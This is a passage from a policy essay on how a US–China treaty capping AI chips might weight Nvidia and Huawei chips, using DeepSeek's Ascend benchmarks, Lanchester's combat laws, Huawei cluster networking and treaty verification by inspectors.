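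DeepSeek's newest figures suggest the opposite. On December 1, 2026, the company released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for paying customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In its published results, at 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour, while a competing chip that DeepSeek did not name earned 318.1 yuan, or 2.7 times as much. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concludes from the released code that the competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or a system built around it. The same report compares the two chips on attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The B200 was 3.2 times as fast when reading a prompt and 2.8 times as fast when writing an answer.

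*硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives the most detailed comparison. Its author read the results off DeepSeek's charts, so the numbers are approximate. The last column below, calculated from the ratios, shows how many B200s a treaty would count as equal to one million 950DTs under each measure.

| Measure | B200 divided by 950DT | B200s equal to one million 950DTs |
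|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 5.8 | 173,000 |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 5.6 | 179,000 |
| Writing answers, 256 users per chip | 2.8 | 359,000 |
| Reading prompts | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| Writing answers, 64 users per chip | 2.1 | 469,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 500,000 |
| Writing answers, 8 users per chip | 1.07 | 931,000 |
| Equal counting | 1.0 | 1,000,000 |

Peak arithmetic ratings overstate the B200's advantage in all of these tests. Even for reading prompts, which should suit the B200, its lead is less than half what the ratings suggest. 钛媒体 attributes this to much of the B200's arithmetic capacity sitting idle, partly because DeepSeek arranges the work to keep response times short and limit communication between chips.

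The near-tie at 8 users per chip is of limited use. Neither arithmetic nor bandwidth predicts it, and both chips are probably waiting for things like messages from other chips. A company would also rarely run an expensive chip for so few people. 钛媒体 infers from how quickly DeepSeek's customers receive answers that the company serves about 64 users per chip.

All these results come from one company and one model. DeepSeek has spent months adapting its software to Ascend chips and has good reason to want them to look competitive. A company with less skill or less help from Huawei would probably do worse. The results also cover only running a model, not training one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A treaty meant to limit the training of new models would need a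 weight based on training performance, which DeepSeek's figures don't provide.

Specialists disagree about how good Huawei's software is. In September 2026 Epoch AI still judged it to be years behind Nvidia's. A month later, Shan and Patel (2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis based partly on their own tests of an Ascend 950PR. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

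Shan and Patel also found that Huawei sells several grades of chip under the name "Ascend 950", with different numbers of working cores and different amounts of memory, because many of its chips and memory stacks fall short of the intended performance. Some of the variants may exist only for testing. The variant they tested was called 950PR_9579, but the chip's management software displayed only "Ascend950PR".

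A treaty that gave every Ascend 950 the same weight would often misstate a chip's computing power. Huawei announced 2 petaFLOPS for the 950DT, but 钛媒体 gives 1.56 as the official figure for the version DeepSeek uses. At the lower speed, a chip would count as 0.39 H100-equivalents instead of 0.505. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would therefore allow China 2.54 million chips at the lower speed, compared with 1.98 million at the announced speed.

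### Which country each measure favors

Under a cap, each government would want low weights for its own chips, as it would for its own tanks. The United States would therefore do better with the measures that make Nvidia's lead look smallest. If each side's limit equaled one million 950DTs, American companies could have 500,000 B200s if chips were weighted by memory bandwidth, but only 173,000 if they were weighted by peak 4-bit speed. China would prefer weighting by peak arithmetic speed. This reverses the usual argument over exports, in which American supporters of controls emphasize how far behind Huawei is.

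Measured performance also favors the United States, at least by DeepSeek's figures, but negotiators would have much to argue about because they would have to choose the model, prompt length, number of users and software for the test. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a comparison that favored Nvidia because the test used faster settings, shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia's chips. Companies also choose tests that favor their own products. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 chip beat the H200 "on selected metrics". In treaty talks, the same company would have an incentive to find the tests on which its chip did worst.

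A government could also submit slow software on purpose. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which an Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. If a treaty based its weights on tests like these, the choice of program could change a chip's weight by a factor of 4.8. Even a test run in good faith would soon be out of date, because engineers keep improving the software. TPP is a cruder measure, but a government cannot lower it by submitting slow software.

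### How to design a chip with a low score

Companies can still design hardware around TPP, as Nvidia did with the H20, which it made for Chinese customers when American export rules limited arithmetic speed. McGuire describes the H20 as a degraded H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, say it marked the upper limit of what Chinese companies could legally obtain before the H200 decision. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35, so it is good at generating answers even though it is poor for training large models.

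The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, so its weight is 0.15. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, a country could own 6.7 million H20s. Together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of one million H100s and more than eleven times that of the 293,000 B300s that fit under the same cap. A government that mainly wanted to run AI models for its companies or its army might therefore prefer H20s, if it could afford that many.

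A manufacturer could also lower a chip's score by removing a fast 4-bit mode that its customers rarely use, or by shifting performance into sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. TPP counts only non-sparse operations, so a chip that was slow at those and fast at sparse ones would score low, although only some models could use its sparse speed.

The obvious remedy for the H20 problem is a separate ceiling on total memory bandwidth. Suppose a treaty limited each country to one million H100-equivalents of arithmetic and to the bandwidth of one million H100s, 3.35 million terabytes a second. The limit on H20s would fall from 6.7 million to about 838,000. The United States could still have 293,000 B300s, which would use only 70% of its bandwidth allowance. China, however, could have only 838,000 Ascend 950DTs instead of 1.98 million, and these would provide 42%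 of the arithmetic the treaty allowed. To use the rest, it would have to choose 950PRs, which have slower memory.

A bandwidth ceiling that stopped an American trick would therefore also hurt Huawei, whose 950DT has over three times as much bandwidth per unit of computing power as the B300. China would probably ask for a higher bandwidth ceiling in return, and the parties would then bargain over two numbers instead of one.

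### Whether a flawed weight is better than none

Supporters of weighting can admit all these flaws and still prefer it to counting every chip equally. Phillips-Robins and Tan say their ratio "is not a perfect answer" but offers the best chance of preserving the American lead while allowing some exports. McGuire calls total computing power the best single metric for comparing what countries can produce.

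DeepSeek's results only modestly support this reply if chips are weighted by peak arithmetic. When each chip serves 256 users, the true ratio is 2.8, so a weight of 5.8 is too high by a factor of 2.1 and equal counting is too low by a factor of 2.8. Weighting is somewhat better in that case, but at 64 users the true ratio is 2.1 and equal counting is closer. At least for serving models, TPP overstates the difference between American and Chinese chips so much that it loses most of its advantage over equal counting.

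A weight between the arithmetic ratio and the bandwidth ratio would do better. The square root of their product, √(5.8 × 2.0), is 3.4. This weight is more accurate than equal counting in every test in the table except the one with 8 users per chip, and in those other tests it is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.7. Negotiators might also accept a middle figure more easily, since neither side would get the measure it liked best.

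Weights are more reliable for comparing successive chips from the same manufacturer. The B300 is worth 3.4 H100s by its 4-bit score, 2.3 by its 8-bit score and 2.4 by memory bandwidth. These figures differ by a factor of 1.5 at most, and all are well above the 1 that equal counting would give. A treaty to keep total computing power from growing depends mostly on comparisons like this one, because much of the growth comes from companies replacing old chips with new ones. Keeping the United States and China level requires comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, and their relative weights can change by a factor of nearly three depending on the measure.

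## Whether greater numbers can make up for lower quality

Even accurate weights can give a misleading total. Adding weights assumes that 4,000 items of weight 1 are worth as much as 1,000 items of weight 4. The case for weighting depends on this being at least roughly true. It may well be false for tanks, but it holds fairly well for AI chips.

### Lanchester's two laws

The English engineer Lanchester (1916) compared ancient and modern battles in *Aircraft in Warfare*. When soldiers fought with swords, a general with twice as many men could not get twice as many into the fighting line, so the extra men mostly waited. With long-range weapons, the whole larger army can fire at once, and each soldier in the smaller army comes under more fire than he can return.

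Suppose A has a items and B has b, and each of A's items destroys targets q times as fast as each of B's. If every item can aim at a particular enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

da/dt = −kb and db/dt = −kqa

Here k is the rate at which one of B's items destroys targets. Multiplying the first equation by qa and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so qa² − b² stays constant throughout the battle. A wins if qa² is greater than b². Under this square law, a side's strength is the quality of its items times the square of their number. Doubling the number of items quadruples a side's strength, but doubling their quality only doubles it.

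Artillery crews often fire into an area without seeing their targets. A larger force then fires more shells but also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel out. Both sides' loss rates are proportional to ab, so qa − b stays constant and a force's strength is its quality times its number. This result, called the linear law, matches the practice of adding up the units' scores.

Lanchester asked how many machine gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen if one gunner did as much damage as 16 riflemen. The linear law gives 63. The square law gives 250, so each gunner is worth only four riflemen. With a quarter as many targets, the enemy can aim four times as much fire at each one, so a gunner survives a quarter as long as a rifleman would.

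Which law applies can also change during a battle. In another of Lanchester's examples, 100 of these gunners face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, the gunners are ahead by 16 × 100 = 1,600 to 1,200. If the riflemen get close enough to aim, they are ahead even after losing half their men, by 600² = 360,000 to 16 × 100² = 160,000.

### How a sum of scores can pick the wrong side

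Suppose A has 1,000 modern tanks with a quality of 4, and B has 3,000 old ones with a quality of 1.

| Measure | A | B | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1,000 | 3,000 | B, by 3 to 1 |
| Sum of scores (linear law) | 4,000 | 3,000 | A, by 1.33 to 1 |
| Square law | 4 million | 9 million | B, by 2.25 to 1 |

Under the linear law, A destroys B's whole force and has 250 tanks left, but under the square law, B destroys A's whole force and has about 2,240 left. In the second case, adding up the scores gives the wrong winner, even though the quality value of 4 is exactly right.

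If Lanchester's square law is true, so that a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number, a treaty that weights tanks by quality is no more accurate than one that counts them equally. If A's modern tanks are each four times as good as B's old ones, a weighted ceiling of 4,000 would let A keep 1,000 tanks and B 4,000, which would make B four times as strong. Under an equal ceiling of 1,000 tanks, A would be four times as strong. The two errors are the same size whatever the quality ratio, q, because a modern tank is worth √q old ones. A weight of q is too high by a factor of √q, and a weight of 1 is too low by the same factor.

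Negotiators could weight each tank by the square root of its quality, so that a tank of quality 4 counts as two. Lanchester did much the same for fleets of unequal ships, adding the square roots of the ships' strengths and squaring the total.

In the square law, a tank's quality is the rate at which it destroys enemies multiplied by how long it survives their fire. A tank that is twice as good at both has a quality of 4 but is worth two ordinary tanks. A score that averaged the two abilities would correctly give it a weight of 2. The US Army's indices took survival into account as well as firepower, so they may be less wrong than the formula suggests.

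Whole divisions are harder to score because they contain different kinds of weapons. *Cutting Some Trees to See the Forest* (Hillestad and Juncosa, 1993) describes firepower scores as an extreme case of combining different weapons into one measure. The Army's armored division equivalents added howitzers, which often fire at areas, to tanks, which are aimed at each other. If losses from the two kinds of fire follow different laws, no single sum can be right for both.

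### Doubts about the square law

Historical battles give the square law little support. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, all using data the institute had compiled, and reports that none established the square law or really established the linear one.

Several of these tests used daily records from two battles of the Second World War, Kursk and the Ardennes. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the Ardennes data. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) found that, with the best coefficients for each, the basic laws all fitted about equally well, but none particularly well. At Kursk, each law explained only about a tenth of the variation in losses.

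A related study of Kursk by Lucas and Dinges got much better results by dividing the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defenses and withdrawal. All the laws then explained about 80% of the variation, but so did assuming average losses for each phase, which suggests that the kind of fighting mattered more than the numbers.

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found a more basic problem with Lanchester's square law, which predicts that a side will lose fewer soldiers per enemy casualty when its advantage in numbers is greater. At Kursk, the Soviet army lost more soldiers per enemy casualty when its advantage was greater. How much small-arms ammunition the German army fired also had no relation to how many German soldiers were in the battle, although Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more.

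Lanchester expected the law to work better at sea and in the air, where gunners aim at individual ships and aircraft. But in *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price report that air combat does not follow it either, and that numbers affect attackers and defenders differently.

The best-known evidence for the law is Engel's 1954 study of the battle for the small island of Iwo Jima. Stymfal (2022), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that after Engel's study the law became a common default for modeling large battles, and that it may work when forces are concentrated.

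Because of these doubts, nobody knows how to turn a tank's quality into a weight, even if everyone agrees on the quality. The doubts don't justify simply adding up the scores, because the linear law also did badly in most of the tests. For modern tanks, the uncertainty hardly matters. Taking the square root would reduce the Army's 1.31 for an M1 to 1.14, and neither figure is far from the 1 used in equal counting. The uncertainty is more serious when the types differ by a factor of 4 or more.

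### Why computing power adds up better

The square law's bonus for numbers applies to weapons that fire at each other, so it has no equivalent for chips. If one chip can do a million operations in some period, two can do two million, provided that somebody can divide the work between them. When the total differs from a simple sum, it is usually lower, because a large group of weak chips loses some of its computing power to communication and breakdowns.

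Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, is the best example of using greater numbers to make up for lower quality. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The performance and power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
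| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Total bandwidth between chips (terabytes a second) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Each Huawei Ascend chip has about a third of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses more than five times as many chips as an Nvidia rack. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* concludes that the greater number more than makes up for the slower chips, and estimates that the system uses 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. To match the rack in 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei would need about 230 chips and 335 kilowatts, compared with the rack's 145 kilowatts. A country with plenty of electricity might accept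 the higher power use.

The comparison also depends on the number format. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* notes that Nvidia's rack is even faster with shorter numbers, including 4-bit ones, which the 910C does not support.

### How the chips communicate

High totals are of little use if the chips spend their time waiting for each other. The CloudMatrix has a non-blocking network, in which all the chips can send data at full speed at once without overloading the shared links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Huawei engineers, reports that a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates outside its own group of eight.

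Huawei connects the 384 accelerators with 448 switch chips. Each of the 48 groups of eight accelerators has seven, and the other 112 connect the groups. Four of the 16 racks contain only communications equipment. Each of the 112 connecting switches has 48 ports, one for every group, so none are free. To add a 49th group at full speed, Huawei would need switches with more ports or another layer of switches.

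Nvidia gives each chip more bandwidth but keeps the fast network small. A chip can send 900 gigabytes a second within the rack. According to Epoch AI, this falls to 100 once data leaves the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside.

Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would connect 8,192 chips, each able to send about 1 terabyte a second into the network. If half of them sent data to the other half at that speed, the links between the halves would have to carry 4,096 terabytes a second, compared with 67 in the CloudMatrix. That is 61 times as much traffic for 21 times as many chips. More layers of switches could in principle handle it, but they would need huge numbers of extra ports and optical modules, which cost money, use power and break down.

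Huawei has therefore arranged its chips in a hierarchy, which *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes. Each rack connects 64 chips, each pod connects 16 racks, or 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches joins the pods. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while distant ones share links that can become congested. The advertised terabyte is the amount a chip can send into the network, and Huawei has not published how much of it can reach a chip at the other end. Google makes a similar compromise in systems of 9,216 chips, so the problem comes more from the size of the system than from any weakness in Chinese engineering.

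### Work that splits easily and work that does not

The work of serving many users is easy to divide among separate systems, because one person's question seldom depends on another's. Two identical systems can serve about twice as many people as one, even if no cable connects them.

A large model may still need many chips for each answer. Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which is made up of many subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. Their system can put a single expert on each of 320 dies, so no die has to run several in turn. Each Huawei 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, slightly more than the 1,850 DeepSeek had reported for each Nvidia H800. The comparison probably favors Huawei, because it controlled its test conditions, whereas DeepSeek was serving real customers. The result is still good evidence that weaker chips can do this work well together.

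Greater numbers help less when each user wants a faster answer. When Zuo and colleagues required a new token for each user every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output per chip fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538. Producing the same amount of text at the faster speed would therefore take 3.6 times as many chips.

Training requires chips to communicate more. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different examples, and the groups combine their results after each step. This needs only modest communication between groups, and the *UB-Mesh* design uses it to spread training over 100,000 chips or more. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single multiplication and constantly exchange partial results. Developers of large models usually combine these methods, keeping the chips that split multiplications close together.

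One thousand Nvidia B300s and 6,750 Ascend 950s have the same combined TPP. In an invented example, each training step takes the B300s 0.9 seconds of arithmetic and 0.1 seconds of communication. The Ascends also need 0.9 seconds for arithmetic, but 0.2 seconds to communicate because there are more of them. Each step takes them 1.1 seconds, so they train at 91% of the B300s' speed. Doubling the number of Ascends would halve the arithmetic time but leave the communication time at 0.2 seconds, so each step would take 0.65 seconds and training would be only 1.7 times as fast.

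Breakdowns also cost the larger group of chips more working time. If each chip fails once in five years on average, the 1,000 B300s will have a failure about every 44 hours and the 6,750 Ascends about every 6.5 hours. If each failure stops the whole run for an hour, the B300s lose about 2% of their time and the Ascends about 13%. Together with slower communication, these stoppages leave the Ascends with about 80% of the B300s' useful output.

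### What this means for the two counting rules

In that example, it would take about 8.4 Ascends to match one B300 in training, so the TPP weight of 6.75 is too low by a factor of 1.24, while equal counting is too low by a factor of 8.4. For tanks that differed in quality by 6.75 to 1, the square law would make both rules wrong by a factor of 2.6. Summed weights are therefore much more accurate for chips than for tanks, at least for work that developers can divide well among chips. Errors in the weights, caused by differences in software or memory bandwidth, are likely to be a bigger problem than errors from adding the weights up.

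A state that relies on numbers loses the most from equal counting. By the square law, and ignoring quality, the CFE Treaty's tank ceiling cut the Warsaw Pact's tank strength by 60% and NATO's by 33%. The larger cut to the Pact suited a treaty meant to prevent surprise attack. A cap that counted chips equally would also hurt China most, though China's numbers only make up for its weaker chips and do not give it an overall lead.

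Without a treaty, Huawei can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix, with 384 chips, is faster in 16-bit arithmetic than the 72-chip Nvidia rack it competes with. Under equal counting, a CloudMatrix would use as much of China's allowance as five and a third Nvidia racks would use of America's, and those racks have 960 petaFLOPS to the CloudMatrix's 300. A ceiling weighted by 16-bit speed would count the CloudMatrix as 120 Nvidia chips, and China's remaining disadvantage would be needing more than twice the electricity for the same speed.

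## What inspectors must check and states must agree under each rule

Weighted totals describe a stock of AI chips fairly well, but a treaty also needs rules that inspectors can check and governments will sign. Defenders of equal counting say weights make a treaty too hard to verify and to agree on. How hard depends on the kind of weight. A treaty can print a fixed weight for each type of chip, such as 3.41 for every B300, or base the weight on how fast the chips run in tests.

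| What inspectors must establish | Equal counting | Fixed weights | Measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the declared chips are there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many there are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The type of each chip | Only whether it counts as an accelerator | Yes | Yes |
| Its configuration, such as working cores and memory | No | Only if versions of a type have different weights | Yes |
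| Its speed in use | No | No | Yes |

Even when every AI chip counts equally, inspectors still have to distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors. An inspector who can recognize an accelerator can usually tell which accelerator it is.

### Checking a data center

Suppose a Chinese company declares a data center with 100,000 Ascend 950s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to check such a claim. Governments willing to let inspectors in could start using it at once. Each state reports its data centers, counts the AI chips in them, and keeps a registry of where each chip is and who owns it. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If someone might move chips between visits, the inspectors can install cameras and watch the exits.

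The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the listed chips are missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would need about the same number of checks at a data center ten times as large. Inspectors also have to search the racks for unlisted chips, since they cannot find those by sampling from the list.

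Fixed weights add little to this work, because inspectors already have to identify each sampled chip to match it with the registry. But they do create a new way to cheat, which is to swap in more powerful chips without changing the count. If the company swapped some servers so that 1,000 of its 100,000 chips were B300s, its computing power would rise by about 6%, from 50,500 H100-equivalents to 53,400. This swap is allowed under equal counting but is a violation under fixed weights, and the same 300 checks would probably find it.

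Forged identities are a bigger problem. A chip's markings usually sit under its cooler, so inspectors would rather query the chip electronically. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including the H100, hold a secret key that could prove their identity, but they doubt that today's chips could protect it from a capable government. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip pass for the original. Scher and Thiergart expect better-protected chips to take at least two years. The notes to the MIRI draft treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, give an estimate of two to five years. Until then, under either rule, inspectors would have to open some servers and look, since a forger could make two chips look like one or a strong chip look like a weak one.

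As another check, the 2025 version of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests comparing a data center's actual power draw with what its declared chips should need. An Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 chips uses about 145 kilowatts, so 100 racks should use 14.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the building draws 17.4 megawatts, it may contain 20 undeclared racks. But inspectors can do this calculation only if they know the type of chip. A building that draws 14.5 megawatts could hold 7,200 of those Nvidia chips or nearly 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Even a treaty that counted every chip as one would therefore benefit from declarations by type. Once inspectors have checked those declarations, they can apply a fixed weight by multiplying it by the number of chips of each type.

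A chip's configuration is harder to check than its type. Huawei sells several grades of chip as the "Ascend 950", and inspectors would have to find out how many cores work in each one and how much memory it has. The owner could change some settings, such as clock speed, after the inspectors left. The treaty could avoid most of these checks by copying the SALT II rule for missiles with MIRVs and counting every chip of a type as the best version. That would put China at a disadvantage, because its slower 950s would use up as much of its allowance as its fastest ones.

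To measure performance, inspectors would have to run a program on the chips or watch the owner run one. They would not need to test many chips. If the speeds of supposedly identical chips have a standard deviation of 10%, testing 100 gives the average to within about 2%. But the owner controls the chips and wants a low score. The chips may also hold customers' data or military work, and the fastest software may be a trade secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure.

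Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, where they could run sensitive computations without exposing secrets. The center could also test chips that inspectors picked at random from working racks. One set of tests would give a weight for every chip of that type, so inspectors elsewhere would only have to check type and configuration. Measured weights would then be fixed weights, updated occasionally. This would remove most of the extra inspection work, but governments would still have to agree on the tests.

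### Chips that inspectors never see

None of these checks, under either rule, helps inspectors find chips that a government does not declare. If a state declares its full allowance and hides another 20% of the same mix of chips, it has 20% more computing power than the treaty permits, whichever rule the treaty uses.

Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because they have no notable physical traits and look like any other computers from a distance. Millions already exist, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A few large hidden sites might be detectable, but a government could use smaller ones. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centers too.

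Stronger chips are easier to hide because fewer of them are needed. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would require about 29,300 B300s or 198,000 Ascend 950s. This gives the United States the same advantage in cheating under either rule.

The best place to start counting is probably the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record chips there and follow them to their data centers. Before each chip shipped, they could also record its type, which would determine how much it counts under a weighted limit.

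The notes to the MIRI draft propose moving most chips that companies already own into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could find these owners through sales records and by interviewing technicians who build data centers. The notes also consider doing this in stages, with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but the later deadline would give states more time to hide chips. Because the stages are defined in H100-equivalents, the search for chips would also require weighting them by capability.

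Data center employees may notice things that cameras miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests stationing inspectors alongside employees, whom they could question about their work, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. An employee might mention a shipment that was never entered in the registry, or a setting that someone changed before a test.

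### How wrong a weight can be

Weighting can be more accurate than equal counting even when the weights are inexact. This matters because critics who drop the complaint about inspection can still argue that nobody knows the right weights. If one chip is truly worth 6.75 of another, equal counting misstates their relative worth by a factor of 6.75, while a weight that is 30% too high misstates it by a factor of 1.3.

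That example has one error. Weighting does worst when one country's chips are weighted too low and the other's too high. The table shows how far apart two countries with equal ceilings would end up if each filled its allowance, for both a large and a small true gap between their chips.

| Rule | True gap of 6.75 | True gap of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 6.75 | 2.1 |
| Weighting, one side's weight 30% too high | 1.3 | 1.3 |
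| Weighting, one side's weight 30% too low | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Weighting, both errors at once | 1.86 | 1.86 |

If one chip is truly 6.75 times as capable as another, the two weights would have to be wrong by 74% in opposite directions before weighting did as badly as equal counting. If the ratio is 2.1, as DeepSeek's figures suggest for serving 64 users per chip, errors of 35% would be enough. Weights are therefore accurate enough to use for chips that differ as much as their peak speeds suggest, but they may be too uncertain for chips that differ by a factor of two, because TPP's known flaws could easily produce errors of 35%.

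A better argument against weights is that owners can exploit errors in them. Suppose a treaty covers five types of chip, with weights that are 30% too low, 15% too low, correct, 15% too high and 30% too high. A country that splits its allowance evenly among the five ends up with about 5% more computing power than the treaty intends, because the errors nearly cancel out. A country that buys only the most underrated type ends up with 43% more. How far a country can exceed the intended ceiling therefore depends on the largest underrating rather than the average error, and manufacturers can increase that underrating by designing a chip around the formula.

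The same argument also applies to equal counting, which underrates the best chip most. NATO exploited this kind of error when it replaced old tanks with M60s. Among chips that differ in capability by 6.75 to 1, the error is much larger than 30%.

One advantage of equal counting is that both governments can see which chip is best, so each knows roughly how its rival will use the rule. A flaw in a capability weight may be visible only to the company that designed the chip, which might know that better software will double the chip's speed within a year. The other side would find out only after the chips were installed. Regularly revising the weights limits the damage, but the states must agree on each revision.

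### Bargaining over the numbers

Small changes in a chip's weight are worth a lot of money. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, cutting the B300's weight by 10% would let American companies own about 326,000 B300s instead of 293,000. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, the extra chips would cost $1.3 billion. American negotiators would therefore argue for a lower weight, and Chinese negotiators would have as much reason to want a higher one.

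The near match between American and Soviet scores in the 1970s is little reassurance, because neither government had produced its scores for bargaining.

Two things might limit disputes over weights. A weight applies to a type of chip, whoever owns it, and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips, so Beijing would use up its own allowance faster if it pushed up the weight of every Nvidia product. Washington has no such reason to hold back, since American companies own few Ascend chips. The makers also advertise their chips' speeds to customers, which makes it awkward for a government to say that its own country's chips are slow.

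Equal counting shortens the talks only if the side with weaker chips accepts an equal ceiling. If China asked for a higher ceiling to make up for its weaker chips, the two sides would still have to bargain over the relative worth of their chips.

States would have to keep updating the weights they agree on, because a chip's performance can change after it is bought. Suppose a treaty uses measured weights, and Chinese engineers write software that makes every Ascend 950 chip 50% faster. The chip's weight should then rise from 0.505 to 0.758. If China already had its full 1.98 million chips, its limit would fall to 1.32 million and it would have to switch off 660,000. To avoid this, it might hold back improvements before each test or refuse the new weight.

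The treaty could apply new weights only to chips made after the change. China would then keep its 1.98 million chips, but each would count for a third less than its actual capability. Weights based on peak speed avoid this problem because better software does not change a chip's peak speed.

Equal counting also needs revision, but less often. A new chip model counts as one unit from the day it ships, without the parties having to meet. They would still have to review which chips are powerful enough to count at all. MIRI's *Summary* of the work on verification says that states will need to adjust this threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues make the same point about their limits on training, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable AI model with the same amount of computing.

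### Who would set the weights

The two governments could write the weights into an annex, as the Montreal Protocol does for gases, or let a technical body set them. With an annex, each government knows its obligations when it signs, and neither can lose part of its allowance without consenting. But they would have to amend the annex for every new chip, and Nvidia alone plans Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman by the end of 2028. Whichever side gained from delay could block the amendment.

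The treatment of an unlisted chip matters a great deal because it can give one side a reason to delay agreement on the chip's weight. The owner will stall if the chip counts as zero until then, and the rival will stall if nobody may use it. A better default would be to count the chip at the highest speed its maker advertises, in whichever number format gives the largest score. An owner who thought this too high would have a reason to hand over some chips for testing.

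A technical body could act faster. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and their verification. The parties could change the training limits after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in these changes because each additional one makes the agreement slower to adapt. According to the draft's notes, its agency would also review the 16-H100 threshold and lower it if necessary.

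Lowering that line would not take any chips away. But under a national cap, a technical body that raised the weight of the Ascend 950 would force China to give up chips, and one that lowered the weight of the B300 would let the United States hold thousands more. Neither government seems likely to give that power to people it does not control. If each had a veto, changing weights through the body would be no faster than amending an annex.

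How much power the body needs depends on the kind of weight. If the annex contains a formula such as TPP and specifies the number format, the body only has to test a new chip's peak speed and multiply. Engineers from both countries could probably settle most cases. If the weight depends on measured performance, the body also has to design the test, and each design choice helps one side. Measured performance is the more accurate weight, but using it requires governments to trust the body more.

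The treaty could limit that trust by letting the body change any weight by at most 10% a year and leaving larger changes to the two governments. The Ascend's weight would then take five years to rise by half, and by then most of those chips would probably be obsolete.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on perplexity

Two American AI companies have a similar dispute about models rather than equipment. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it had two equally likely choices. The logarithm of perplexity is called loss, and lower is better for both. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and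 monitor AI better.

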